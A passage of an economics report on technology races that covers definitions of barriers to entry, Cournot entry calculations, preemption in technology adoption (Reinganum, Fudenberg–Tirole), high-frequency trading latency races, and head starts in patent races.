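# First-mover advantage and entry costs in technology races

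## What a technology race is and what counts as a barrier to entry

A technology race is competition in which a firm's reward depends on reaching or adopting a technology before its rivals do. Chipmakers race to bring a new manufacturing process into production, and AI developers race to release the most capable model. These firms commit large sums before they know who will win. Much of the theory goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who described capitalism as a process of "creative destruction", in which new products and methods ruin the firms that depend on old ones. Later economists have asked when a firm should pay for a costly new technology and why others sometimes fail to follow once one firm has done so.

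A few firms make nearly all of the world's advanced processors, and for decades most personal computers ran one company's operating system. This concentration is hard to reconcile with hyper-competition, the name the strategy scholar Richard D'Aveni gave in 1994 to rivalry so fast that no single advantage lasts long. *Hypercompetition*, a review of 131 studies (Lindskov, 2022), quotes his description of aggressive newcomers who "move into markets easily and rapidly" and wear down the large established firm. D'Aveni counted barriers to entry among the strategic ideas that no longer hold once competition speeds up. If he was right, a fast-moving market should have many competitors.

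The conflict eases once one separates competition for a market from competition within it, as Evans and Schmalensee did in *Some Economic Aspects of Antitrust Analysis in Dynamically Competitive Industries* (2002). Within a market, firms sell similar products at the same time and undercut one another. In competition for a market, firms race to develop the product that will replace the current leader's, and the winner takes most of the sales for a while. Heavy spending on research tends to leave few sellers, because a firm needs a large volume of sales to pay for it, but the leading firms can still change quickly. Evans and Schmalensee compared the twenty most valuable American-listed companies of 1970, 1985 and 2000, and found that only five companies from the two earlier lists were also on the last.

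So a market can have one seller in any given year and a different one each decade. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) models this formally. The incumbent has a limited edge within each technological regime, and a change of regime reopens the contest. Its examples are Nokia's lead in simple mobile phones and Kodak's in film. The model takes changes of regime as given, which is a large assumption. If they stop coming, or if preparing for the next contest costs so much that only the present leader can afford it, fierce competition to be first can end in a market that few can enter. The rest of this report examines when that happens.

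### Whether advantages have become shorter-lived

Researchers have tested the trend that D'Aveni claimed. McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2003), in *Same as It Ever Was*, reasoned that faster competition should make profits less stable. In their example, 100 businesses must each choose a technology repeatedly, and at every choice 80% of them keep their performance steady while the rest gain or lose ground. Over a decade, 64 businesses stay steady if the choice comes every five years, compared with about 11 if it comes every year.

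In data on American businesses from 1978 to 1997, stability fell until the late 1980s and then recovered, so the trend D'Aveni's book described had already reversed when the book came out.

Wiggins and Ruefli, in *Schumpeter's ghost*, concluded the opposite, that advantage had become significantly harder to sustain. They had studied different firms, only those with at least ten straight years of superior results. Vaaler and McNamara (2010), in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?*, partly settled the disagreement by studying 2,309 businesses in 31 research-intensive industries. Across the whole sample, they found no lasting rise in instability and no real difference from other industries. Among the very highest performers, however, they found that superior profits had become harder to keep. That exception matters here because a race is a contest for the top position,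 but the data stop in 1997.

More recent evidence suggests that leading firms' advantages have not become shorter-lived. *The search for hypercompetition* (Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer, 2020) followed 266 Danish firms from 1980 to 2017 and found that unusual profits lasted as long at the end as at the beginning, though slightly fewer firms survived. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) measured how often leading US firms lose their place and found that the rate rose for several decades after 1970 but has dropped sharply since 2000. The same team's later summary, *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), set aside mergers, lobbying and research spending as explanations because the gaps between top firms and the next tier on those measures had not changed in step with the decline, while the gap in spending on proprietary software had. If the team is right, information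 technology has helped to protect leading firms, though many writers expected it to make them less secure.

A market's leaders can be secure without the market being concentrated. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, and a common measure is the combined share of the largest four. *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (Atkinson and Lage de Sousa, 2021), a think-tank report, finds that the American average rose by one percentage point between 2002 and 2017. Leaders can also keep their positions when imitators arrive quickly, because a rival can enter early and stay small. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery) cites a study of 46 major product innovations in which the average wait for the first competitor fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products from 1967 to 1986.

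Hyper-competition therefore has weak support as a description of the whole economy, and Lindskov's review found that the field still has no agreed way to measure it. It may fit particular markets at particular times. But these studies pool firms from several industries, not all of which are strictly technology races, so the averages cannot establish what happens in chips or software, and finding that out requires looking at costs.

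### Rival definitions of a barrier to entry

Suppose a chip factory costs every firm the same to build. This cost is fixed, meaning that it does not vary with the number of chips a firm makes while it stays in business. Part of it is also sunk, meaning that the firm cannot get it back by leaving the market. The firm may be able to sell the building, but not recover what it spent perfecting a process for one product. Industries of this kind spend little on each extra unit. Evans and Schmalensee report that materials accounted for 19% of revenue in semiconductor manufacturing in the late 1990s, compared with 52% in manufacturing as a whole.

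Fixed costs alone need not keep new firms out. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, recalls the argument from contestability theory that if an outsider could build a factory, sell chips while the price was high and recover its whole investment on leaving, even a sole producer would have to keep its price close to cost. Sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover when it leaves, rule out such hit-and-run entry.

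Whether the factory is then a "barrier to entry" depends on the definition used. The dispute over definitions began with two American economists, Joe Bain and George Stigler. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) traces it through later variants by James Ferguson and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, then adds two definitions from McAfee and Mialon's own work with Michael Williams.

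| Definition | What counts as a barrier | The factory that costs every firm the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bain, 1956 | An advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms | A barrier, if prices stay high and nobody enters |
| Stigler, 1968 | A cost of producing that entrants must bear and firms already in the industry do not | No barrier, since everyone pays |
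| Ferguson, 1974 | A factor that makes entry unprofitable while established firms price above marginal cost and persistently earn a monopoly return | A barrier only where it leaves monopoly profits |
| Von Weizsäcker, 1980 | A cost that meets Stigler's test and also distorts the use of society's resources | No barrier |
| McAfee and Mialon, "economic" barrier | A cost that entrants must incur and incumbents do not, or never had to | No barrier |
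| McAfee and Mialon, "antitrust" barrier | A cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than immediate, equally costly entry would | A barrier, if uncertainty makes firms wait |

Stigler's wording is ambiguous about costs the incumbent has already paid. An entrant must pay to build a factory and an incumbent with a finished one no longer does, so one could argue that the cost of the factory is a barrier under his definition. McAfee and Mialon's definition of an economic barrier excludes this cost, because it covers only costs the incumbent "never had to" pay.

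Their antitrust barrier depends on timing. A firm that builds at once gives up the option of waiting to see whether demand holds up, and that option is worth more when more of the cost is sunk. Sunk cost and uncertainty together therefore delay entry, even where neither would alone. When each generation of chips sells well for only a few years, a two-year delay can cost a follower most of the profit.

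Courts have decided lawsuits based on which definition they chose. As McAfee and Mialon recount, an American appeals court in 1984 followed Bain and treated the large capital outlay needed in telecommunications as an important barrier. Two years later, another court followed Stigler and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

### How many firms fit in a market

A small calculation shows which definition is more useful for predicting entry. It uses Schmalensee's model with larger numbers and assumes Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given.

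Suppose buyers want 120 − *P* units a year at price *P*, and each unit costs nothing to make once a firm has its factory. If the other firms together produce *R*, a firm that produces *q* earns *q*(120 − *R* − *q*), which is largest when *q* is half of 120 − *R*. If *n* identical firms all choose their output this way, each produces 120/(*n* + 1). The price is also 120/(*n* + 1), so each firm earns 14,400/(*n* + 1)² a year before paying for its factory.

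| Firms in the market | Price | Each firm's yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 |
| 4 | 24 | 576 |
| 5 | 20 | 400 |

We can spread the sunk cost of entry over the factory's life to get a yearly cost. If that cost is 500, the market supports four firms, because a fifth would earn only 400. If it is 1,000, the market supports two. If it is 2,000, the market supports only one, which earns 3,600 a year and keeps 1,600 after paying for the factory. If a second firm entered, each would earn 1,600 before the factory cost and lose 400 a year after it, so the second firm does not enter.

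By Stigler's test the entrant faces no barrier, since both firms would pay the same 2,000. Schmalensee argues that the number of entrants depends on the cost an entrant must sink, regardless of what the incumbent paid, and he takes that sunk cost as the natural measure of the barrier's height. His view is close to Bain's.

McAfee and Mialon are more doubtful that scale deters entry. They argue that an incumbent may cut its output after another firm enters, leaving the newcomer room to make a profit, so economies of scale deter entry only where customers are reluctant to switch. In the model, however, scale combined with an unrecoverable cost deters entry even though customers switch freely. The incumbent cuts its output from 60 to 40, but the second firm still cannot cover its cost of 2,000.

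Harder competition after entry leaves room for even fewer firms. Suppose two firms with identical chips undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of making one more chip, which here is zero. Neither could pay for its factory, so any entry cost at all would leave room for only one firm. This partly answers the puzzle about hyper-competition, because fewer firms can afford to be in a market when they expect fiercer rivalry there.

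Adding firms to a market can also reduce the combined gain to buyers and firms. With an entry cost of 500, buyers gain 4,608 a year from a market of four firms and only 1,800 from a monopoly. But when the firms' profits are included, the total is 4,912 with four firms and 4,900 with one, because nearly all of the buyers' extra gain comes out of profits or is offset by the cost of duplicate factories. The total is highest, at 5,400, with two firms. Schmalensee prefers Bain's approach for American antitrust law because he reads that law as concerned with buyers.

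The calculation assumes that the entry cost is outside the firms' control. But firms often set it themselves by outspending one another on research, and economists then call it an endogenous sunk cost.

### What being first adds

The figures show how many firms the market can support, but not which ones. With an entry cost of 500, the first firm to build and the fourth earn the same 576. With an entry cost of 2,000, the market can support only one firm. Each firm would like to be that one, so firms may be tempted into preemption, which means acting earlier than they otherwise would so that a rival cannot act first. The first mover does better than later entrants only if they differ in some other way.

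Lieberman and Montgomery have spent much of their careers on what that something is. In 1988 they traced first-mover advantages to three sources:

- a lead in technology, which a firm may protect through patents or secrecy, or through learning by doing, the fall in unit cost as its cumulative output grows
- early control of scarce assets, such as raw materials or good locations
- switching costs, the money and effort a customer must spend to change supplier

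They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Any of these can be included in the calculation. When the factory cost 1,000, there was room for two firms. Suppose a follower must also spend 700 a year to win customers away from the first mover. Its costs are now 1,700 against earnings of 1,600, so it stays out, and the first mover's yearly profit rises from 600 to 2,600. The extra 700 is a barrier even by Stigler's definition, because only the follower has to pay it.

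"First" can mean first to develop a technology, first to sell a product or first to build up a market, and these may be three different firms. A historical study of 36 product categories by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that 47% of market pioneers failed, against 8% of early market leaders. It counted Xerox as a latecomer to copiers, although Lieberman and Montgomery count it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Other samples make pioneers look more successful than they were. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, early research included many "pioneers" that had entered after the real one failed.

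With those cautions, early entrants tend to hold larger market shares. In American money-market funds, which are easy to imitate, Lieberman and Montgomery report average shares of 29.2% for first movers, 19.2% for second and 5.7% for third. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (2026) covers add-on programs for online shops and finds that an early mover has the largest application in 31 of 54 categories. But size seems to explain much of this advantage, since 54% of the early movers in their category's top five are still growing, compared with 25% of the other early movers. Pioneers do less well on profits than on market share. In one large set of business data, they were more profitable than later entrants for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. A correlation between early entry and success is also weak evidence that entering early causes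 success, because a capable firm may enter early and do well for the same underlying reasons.

Going first also has disadvantages. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists four advantages for late entrants. They can free-ride on the first mover's investments. They can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A major change in the technology may give them a new way to enter the market. And the incumbent may be slow to adapt, sometimes because a better product would reduce sales of its existing one.

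Free-riding alone can reverse the advantage. Lieberman and Montgomery cite the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent. Suppose the same ratio applied in the market with room for one, so that the first mover pays 2,000 a year and a follower pays 1,300. The follower enters because its share of the market is worth 1,600, which leaves a profit of 300. The first mover also takes in 1,600 but loses 400, so a firm that expected this outcome would prefer to let another firm go first.

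## When to adopt a costly technology if a rival may adopt first

The calculations so far have treated entry as a single yes-or-no choice. In most technology races a firm also chooses when to pay, and it has a good reason to wait, because new equipment tends to get cheaper. American steelmakers waited a long time to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance that dates from 1949. According to *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), the first major American producer adopted it in 1964. The furnace accounted for 12% of the country's steel capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980.

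A firm that waits for a technology's price to fall may let a rival adopt it first. Economists have studied this trade-off with two models that make similar assumptions about costs and profits but differ on whether a firm can react to its rival's moves. That difference determines whether the first mover keeps the gains from adopting first.

### Firms that commit to a date

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two identical firms that learn of a new cost-cutting technology at the same time. The cost of adopting it falls over time. The first firm to adopt takes business from the other and gains more from adopting than the second firm will. Each firm picks an adoption date at the start and must keep to it whatever its rival does.

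Suppose two firms can each adopt a technology that costs 100 today and gets 10% cheaper each year. The interest rate is also 10%, and both rates are continuous. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, 10 a year while it is the only adopter, and 4 a year once both have adopted.

Delay saves a firm money at a rate of 20% of the current cost per year, 10% because the price is falling and 10% because the firm earns interest on the money it hasn't spent. So it should wait as long as this saving is more than the yearly profit it gives up. The follower gives up 4 a year, so it waits until the cost has fallen to 20, at year 16.1. Its profits from then on are worth 40 at that date, which leaves 20 after the cost, or 4 in today's money. A first mover with no fear of a rival adopting first gives up 10 a year, so it waits only until the cost is 50, at year 6.9. It then has the market to itself for about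 nine years. In today's money, it takes in 38 and pays 25, for a payoff of 13.

These two dates form an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its own date alone. If the follower adopted just before year 6.9 instead, its rival, having committed to year 6.9, would still adopt then, and the two firms would share the market almost from the start. Each would take in 20 in today's money and pay 25, so the follower would lose 5 instead of earning 4.

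Identical firms therefore adopt at different dates and earn different amounts. In a second article, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Reinganum showed that firms still adopt one after another when there are many of them, even in the limiting case of infinitely many. Her result is one explanation for why technologies spread slowly through an industry even when every firm knows exactly what they are worth.

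The weak point is the assumption that firms commit to their adoption dates. A firm that has just seen its rival adopt at year 6.8 would do much better to postpone its own adoption to year 16.1, and in most industries it would be free to do so.

### Firms that watch and react

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped the assumption that firms commit to their plans. In their model, each firm sees at once whether the other has adopted and can change its plans. This makes adopting first much more attractive. A firm that adopts just before year 6.9 can expect its rival to wait until year 16.1, so it gets almost 13, whereas with commitment it would have lost 5.

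The table shows each firm's payoff, in today's money, for different dates of first adoption. The follower always waits until year 16.1 to adopt, so its payoff is always 4.

| Year of first adoption | Cost at that date | First mover's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −12 | 4 |
| 1 | 90 | −3.4 | 4 |
| 2.2 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 67 | 10.1 | 4 |
| 6.9 | 50 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 37 | 11.3 | 4 |
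| 16.1 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

The third column comes from a formula. Let *x* be today's value of 1 received at the date of first adoption, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the date gets later. The first mover's monopoly is worth 100(*x* − 0.2), its later share of the market is worth 8, and its cost is 100*x*². Its payoff is therefore 100*x* − 100*x*² − 12.

Each firm would like to be the first to adopt, at year 6.9. If one plans to adopt then, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier, because it gets nearly 13 instead of 4. The first firm can foresee this and plan to adopt even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every date when adopting first yields more than 4, so the first adoption happens at year 2.2. Before then, a firm would rather let its rival adopt first and get 4 as the follower.

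The threat of preemption reduces the first mover's payoff from 13 to 4. Its monopoly now lasts almost 14 years, which adds 30 to its income in today's money, but adopting so early adds 39 to its costs. Economists call this rent dissipation, meaning that firms use up a prize through the costs of competing for it. Together the two firms get 8, compared with 17 when they could commit to adoption dates.

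If both firms adopted at year 2.2, each would lose 32, so the model needs a way to keep them from adopting together. Fudenberg and Tirole let each firm adopt with some probability at each moment. Steg (2016) confirmed in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* that this is the right limit of a game played in very short periods. If neither firm has adopted by year 6.9, each then adopts with probability one-half in each period. A firm that adopts gets 13 if it is alone and loses 5 if its rival adopts too, an average of 4, which is what it would get by waiting. At year 2.2, the chance that both adopt at once disappears, and each firm is equally likely to be first.

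Evidence that firms adopt early to forestall rivals is limited. Hoppe's survey cites a study by David Genesove of American daily newspapers deciding in the 1960s whether to buy offset presses. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy an offset press. That fits the theory, since a paper without a rival has no reason to hurry, but a town that has lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest in a press.

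The evidence from hospitals is more mixed. *Paying for Progress* (El Amrani and Evdokimova, 2026) cites a study by Philipp Schmidt-Dengler of when American hospitals bought MRI scanners. Competition affected the timing more through the patients that hospitals took from one another than through the wish to act before a rival could. El Amrani and Evdokimova's own study, of a new way of replacing heart valves, estimates that the patients a hospital attracts by offering it account for nine-tenths of the value of adopting. In theory, too, going first is worthwhile because it takes business from rivals, but a hospital can value that business without adopting earlier than it would have liked.

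### When both firms hold off

In the example, the firms had no existing business to protect. Suppose instead that each has an old product that earns 3.5 a year until one of them adopts the new technology. After that, a firm without the new technology earns nothing, and adopters earn 10 or 4 as before.

If the firms race, the first adoption still comes at year 2.2, and each firm gets 11. If both wait until year 36.9, when the cost has fallen to 2.5, each gets 35.1. A firm that adopted before the other at the best time, around year 11, would get only 33.6. So neither firm adopts early, and the technology stays unused for nearly 37 years without any agreement between them.

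According to Steg, late joint adoption is an equilibrium if the firms can get at least as much by adopting together as either could by adopting first. With these numbers, the old product must earn at least 3 a year. Racing to adopt first is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Two incumbents with similar, profitable products might well wait, but a newcomer with no old product would not have that reason to.

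### Three or more firms

Fudenberg and Tirole found that equal payoffs are guaranteed for two firms but not for more. In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) showed that payoffs are equal for any number of firms if a firm that has not yet adopted earns the same amount regardless of how many rivals have adopted.

The original example meets that condition because a non-adopter always earns nothing. If there is a third firm, and each firm earns 2 a year once all three have adopted, the last firm adopts at year 23 and gets a payoff of 1. Competition to avoid being last brings the second adoption forward to year 12, and competition to be first brings the first adoption forward to year 3.6, so the other two firms also get 1.

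Adding a third firm leaves every firm poorer and, more surprisingly, delays the first adoption, which came at year 2.2 with two firms. Competition to be second shortens the first adopter's monopoly from almost 14 years to about eight and a half, so being first is worth less and firms will pay less for it.

Firms can earn different payoffs when each adoption also reduces what the remaining firms earn from their old products. Once one of three firms, A, B and C, has adopted, the other two may either race or hold off, like the two incumbents above. Suppose everyone expects B and C to hold off if A adopts first, but expects the remaining two firms to race if B or C adopts first. A can then expect a long monopoly. B and C cannot get the same monopoly by adopting before A, because that would set off a race. Preemption therefore no longer removes the first mover's advantage, and A can end up with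 more than the others.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler also showed that racing can make firms adopt at the same moment. If two adopters earned 8 a year each in the three-firm example, competition to be second would move the second adoption to year 3.6. Even a first mover with no threat from rivals would not want to adopt that early, so no firm pays extra to be ahead, and the first two adopt together. A race can therefore lead firms to adopt in quick succession without learning from one another, though researchers have often taken this pattern as evidence of learning.

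### When only one adopter can make a profit

With two firms, the follower never enters if both would earn nothing once both had adopted, like the two chipmakers in the earlier example that undercut each other on price.

A firm with no rival would wait until year 6.9, pay 50 and then earn 10 a year forever, a plan worth 25 in today's money. A firm with a rival cannot wait, because coming second is worth nothing and each firm is willing to adopt first at any date that leaves even a small gain. The first adoption therefore happens in year 0, when the winner pays 100 for a permanent monopoly worth exactly 100, leaving a payoff of zero.

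Firms compete as hard as they can to be first, and no second firm ever follows the winner into the market. Yet the monopolist earns only 10 a year on an outlay of 100, the same as it would have earned in interest. Ferguson's definition of a barrier to entry requires a persistent monopoly return, so on one reading this market has no barrier.

*Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) models firms that can repeatedly adopt improved versions of a technology. If the firms compete on price, one firm makes every adoption, so a firm that loses the first race does not adopt the later, better versions either. The present value of the adopting firm's total profits is zero.

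An example with one new technology suggests why the same firm keeps winning the race to adopt. Suppose the leader can make a unit for 6, its rival can make one for 8, and the new technology would cut the cost to 5. The firm with the lower cost gets the whole market by charging just under the other's cost. The leader would earn 3 per unit by adopting (8 minus 5), while the rival would earn only 1 (6 minus 5) because it would be competing against a lower-cost firm. The leader will therefore pay more for each new version. But it must adopt early enough to forestall its rival every time, and the cost of doing so uses up its profits.

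The result depends on how firms compete. Riordan and Salant found that it need not hold under Cournot competition, where a firm with higher costs can still make some profit. Hoppe notes that in that case firms may take turns adopting.

A firm can therefore be entrenched after a race without any excess profit before it. Because a hard-fought race can end in a secure monopoly, observers cannot infer from the monopoly that the race was easy, and regulators cannot count on competition afterwards. Buyers get the technology sooner, at year 0 in the example instead of year 6.9, but they permanently have only one seller.

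Real races probably dissipate less than this, because the model assumes that the firms are identical and know it. If one firm could adopt for 80 when its rival had to pay 100, it would still adopt at once but keep 20. According to Hoppe, Kenneth Hendricks found that some of the first mover's gain survives when firms are unsure how capable their rivals are. *Preemption and rent dissipation under price competition* reports no dissipation when demand is volatile enough, since uncertain demand gives firms a reason to wait. Firms may also wait because the technology is improving, which the example ignores.

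### Paying for speed in financial markets

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. They spend heavily to be faster than one another, so high-frequency trading is a natural place to look for rent dissipation.

The race arises because most exchanges handle messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and when news changes what a share is worth, those offers are out of date. The traders who posted them try to cancel, while others try to trade at the old prices first. The outcome depends on whose message arrives first, even if everyone saw the news at the same moment. Trading on out-of-date offers in this way is called latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives.

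*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) describes how much firms will pay for a small gain in speed. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within about three years, microwave links had cut it to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

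Budish and colleagues measured one prize in this race, the profit from brief price gaps between a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Both follow the S&P 500 share index, so their prices should move together. When one price moves first, a fast trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. They counted about a thousand such opportunities a day, together worth around $75 million a year. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but the typical profit on each unit traded stayed the same. Firms had become much faster without reducing the prize, so each needed better equipment just to keep its chance of winning.

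Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. All the firms would be better off if none paid for speed, but each gains by paying when the others do not. In their model, ordinary investors fund this spending, because traders who post offers expect to lose some of these races and set worse prices to cover the loss.

The race differs from the adoption examples in how the prize is used up. Several firms can buy the same speed and then compete thousands of times a day, so they use up the prize mainly by duplicating one another's spending, whereas in the examples one firm used it up by adopting too early. The data support the claim that a prize persists and firms pay for a better chance at it. They do not include the firms' total spending, so they cannot show that the costs consume the whole prize.

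### Races on the London Stock Exchange

An estimate for one pair of products is weak evidence about the market as a whole, and ordinary trading records don't help much. They include trades and successful cancellations but omit attempts that came too late, so researchers can't use them to identify who lost a race.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, overcame this problem with the help of Britain's financial regulator. It used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for FTSE 350 shares on 43 trading days in autumn 2015, about 2.2 billion messages in all. The exchange's equipment recorded when each message reached the outer edge of its computer system, which serves as the finishing line.

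They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and in the same direction, and at least one succeeded while another failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it, usually within about 180 millionths of a second.

By this definition, each share in the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the losing message had arrived first, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up roughly a fifth of all trading. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in British shares were worth about £60 million a year in total. Scaling this up to share markets worldwide gives about $5 billion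 a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race.

The top three firms won about 55% of races and the top six won 82%. The top six also accounted for 87% of losses. In FTSE 100 races, the most successful firm won 21% and lost 18%, while the second won 18% and lost 27%. An American trading executive told one of the researchers that about seven firms were in the "lead lap" in the United States around that time.

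The cost of speed may keep other firms out. The figures are consistent with this explanation, since a firm without the latest equipment would almost never win and so has little reason to take part. Several firms of similar speed share the prize, which rules out a single entrenched winner of the kind Riordan and Salant describe.

But the figures do not measure entry costs, which would require knowing what a seventh firm would have to spend to match the top six and how much it would then win. If profits are proportional to wins, each of the six made an average of about £8 million a year from races in British shares. That might be far too little to pay for a fast trading system, or more than enough for a firm that already uses the same system in other markets. Skilled staff and better software could also explain why wins were so concentrated. Nine weeks of data cannot show whether firms were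 entering or leaving, or whether the same firms remained the top six.

Other firms had not left the market either. Participants outside the top six posted about 58% of the offers that traders took in races, and they often lost money to the faster firms.

The $5 billion is also the size of the prize before costs, so it does not measure how much the racers keep. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study of Swedish data by Matthew Baron and others, in which faster trading firms earned significantly more than slower ones. This suggests that the racers do not all do equally well, although a faster firm probably also spends more.

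Later researchers have struggled to update the London figures because few have access to failed messages. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines the public data feed of CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and finds separate transactions within a few millionths of a second of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but researchers cannot confirm this from the feed because it does not show who lost.

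*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies one kind of arbitrage on the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Kraken. On Binance, the typical gap between the first and second steps of the main type of trade fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Profit per sequence of trades fell over the same period, whereas Budish and colleagues had found it constant. Competition may therefore reduce the profit from winning the race in some markets, as well as raise the cost of winning it.

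Some of what trading firms spend on the race for speed goes to the exchanges. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, find that exchanges compete hard on trading fees but earn excess profits by selling speed, for example through faster access to their data. An exchange could end the race by matching orders in batches, perhaps once a second, so that a lead of a few millionths of a second would hardly matter. But it would lose the income from selling speed, so it has a reason to keep the race going.

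*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines another remedy, in which traders bid openly for the right to go first. It studies how such an auction works alongside a race on blockchains, where failed attempts are public and cost money. The winner may still give up most of the prize, but the money goes to the seller of priority instead of being spent on another cable between New York and Chicago.

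## When a small head start decides a race and when followers overtake

In the adoption examples, the firms started level, and the winner often paid heavily to be first. In a research race, one firm may start ahead. A laboratory that has worked on a problem for a year has usually learned something a new one has not. If the second firm can never catch up, it may decide not to compete, and the first can then take its time.

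Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked how large a lead must be to make the follower give up. In some races any lead is enough, even a day. In others the follower keeps going because it has a chance of leapfrogging (overtaking) the leader.

### Why a month's lead can be enough

In the basic model, two firms compete for one patent, and one starts earlier. Each pays the same amount per year while it does research, and its chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has put in. Each firm can see whether the other is still working, and a firm that stops cannot start again.

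The result holds only if research is profitable for a firm that does it alone and unprofitable for two firms that both continue until one succeeds. A firm with a current discovery rate of *μ* has expected yearly earnings of *μV* − *c*, where *V* is the value of the patent and *c* is the yearly cost of research. These earnings are negative at first and positive later. Discounted for interest and for the chance that the race is already over, they must add up to more than zero for a lone firm. With two equal firms, the race tends to end sooner, before expected earnings turn positive, and the sum for each firm must be less than zero.

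Suppose the patent is worth 100 and research costs 10 a year. A firm needs five years of preparation, during which it cannot make the discovery, and then an average of four years of searching. Ignoring interest, a lone firm spends 50 on preparation and an average of 40 on searching, so it expects to gain 10. If two firms start together and neither drops out, the first discovery comes after an average of two years of searching. Each firm spends 50 on preparation and an average of 20 on searching for an even chance of the patent, so each expects to lose 20.

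The table shows what each firm could expect once one of them has a one-month head start, if both carried on to the end.

| Leader's remaining preparation | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.92 years (the follower starts) | −18.5 | −20.6 |
| 3.06 years | 0 | −2.1 |
| 2.86 years | 2.1 | 0 |
| None | 30.6 | 28.6 |

Once the leader has 3.06 years of preparation left, it breaks even whatever the follower does, so the follower can no longer drive it out. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can work this out in advance, and they know that anything the follower spends before then would be wasted. The follower therefore never starts, and the leader continues alone and makes the full gain of 10.

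If both had carried on, the follower would have won the patent 49% of the time. It still stays out because the leader is always slightly closer to the point past which it would not drop out.

If the patent were worth 150 instead, two equal firms that both carried on would each gain 5. A follower one month behind would still gain almost 4, so it would enter, and the leader could not stop it. A head start shuts out rivals only where the market is too small to support two research programmes.

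The outcome also depends on neither firm being able to commit in advance. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if the follower could commit to continuing regardless, there would be an equilibrium in which the leader quits. In a different model, *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) studies two firms that could each survive alone but not together, and finds that the firm with the better technology can also be the one that leaves in equilibrium. Abbring and colleagues set those equilibria aside, partly because more profitable firms tend to survive longer in the data.

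If a firm has a visible and permanent lead, it can be the only one doing research in its market without any fierce competition beforehand. Unlike the first adopter whose rival could move just before it, the leader does not have to spend its profit on staying ahead.

### How followers get back into the race

The follower in the example knows it will always be behind. Fudenberg and colleagues changed the model in two ways that remove this certainty, and each change restored competition.

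One change is to split the research into two stages. Suppose the first stage, instead of five years of preparation, is a search for a preliminary breakthrough that takes five years on average but could come at any time. Everyone learns of the breakthrough immediately. The firm that makes it can expect to gain 60 from the second stage if its rival quits. The rival does quit, because its own breakthrough would now be worth only 30 and would cost 50 on average to reach.

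While neither firm has made the breakthrough, both have reason to continue. The first breakthrough takes two and a half years on average, by which time each firm has spent 25 for an even chance of 60, an expected gain of 5. If both continued until one had the patent, each would lose about 6, so the market still has room for only one firm in the end. Which firm remains depends on luck in the first stage, and it may well be the one that started later.

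In this simplified version, a head start helps only if it produces the breakthrough. Fudenberg and colleagues also analysed a race in which the chance of a breakthrough rises with experience, so an early start helps in itself. Depending on the parameter values, the follower quits at once, works until a certain date and then quits, or quits only if the leader makes the breakthrough early enough to discourage it.

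The other change is that each firm learns what its rival did only after the period is over. In this version the firms advance in steps, and in any period a firm can take one step, or two at more than double the cost. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the one that has advanced further, and chance settles a tie.

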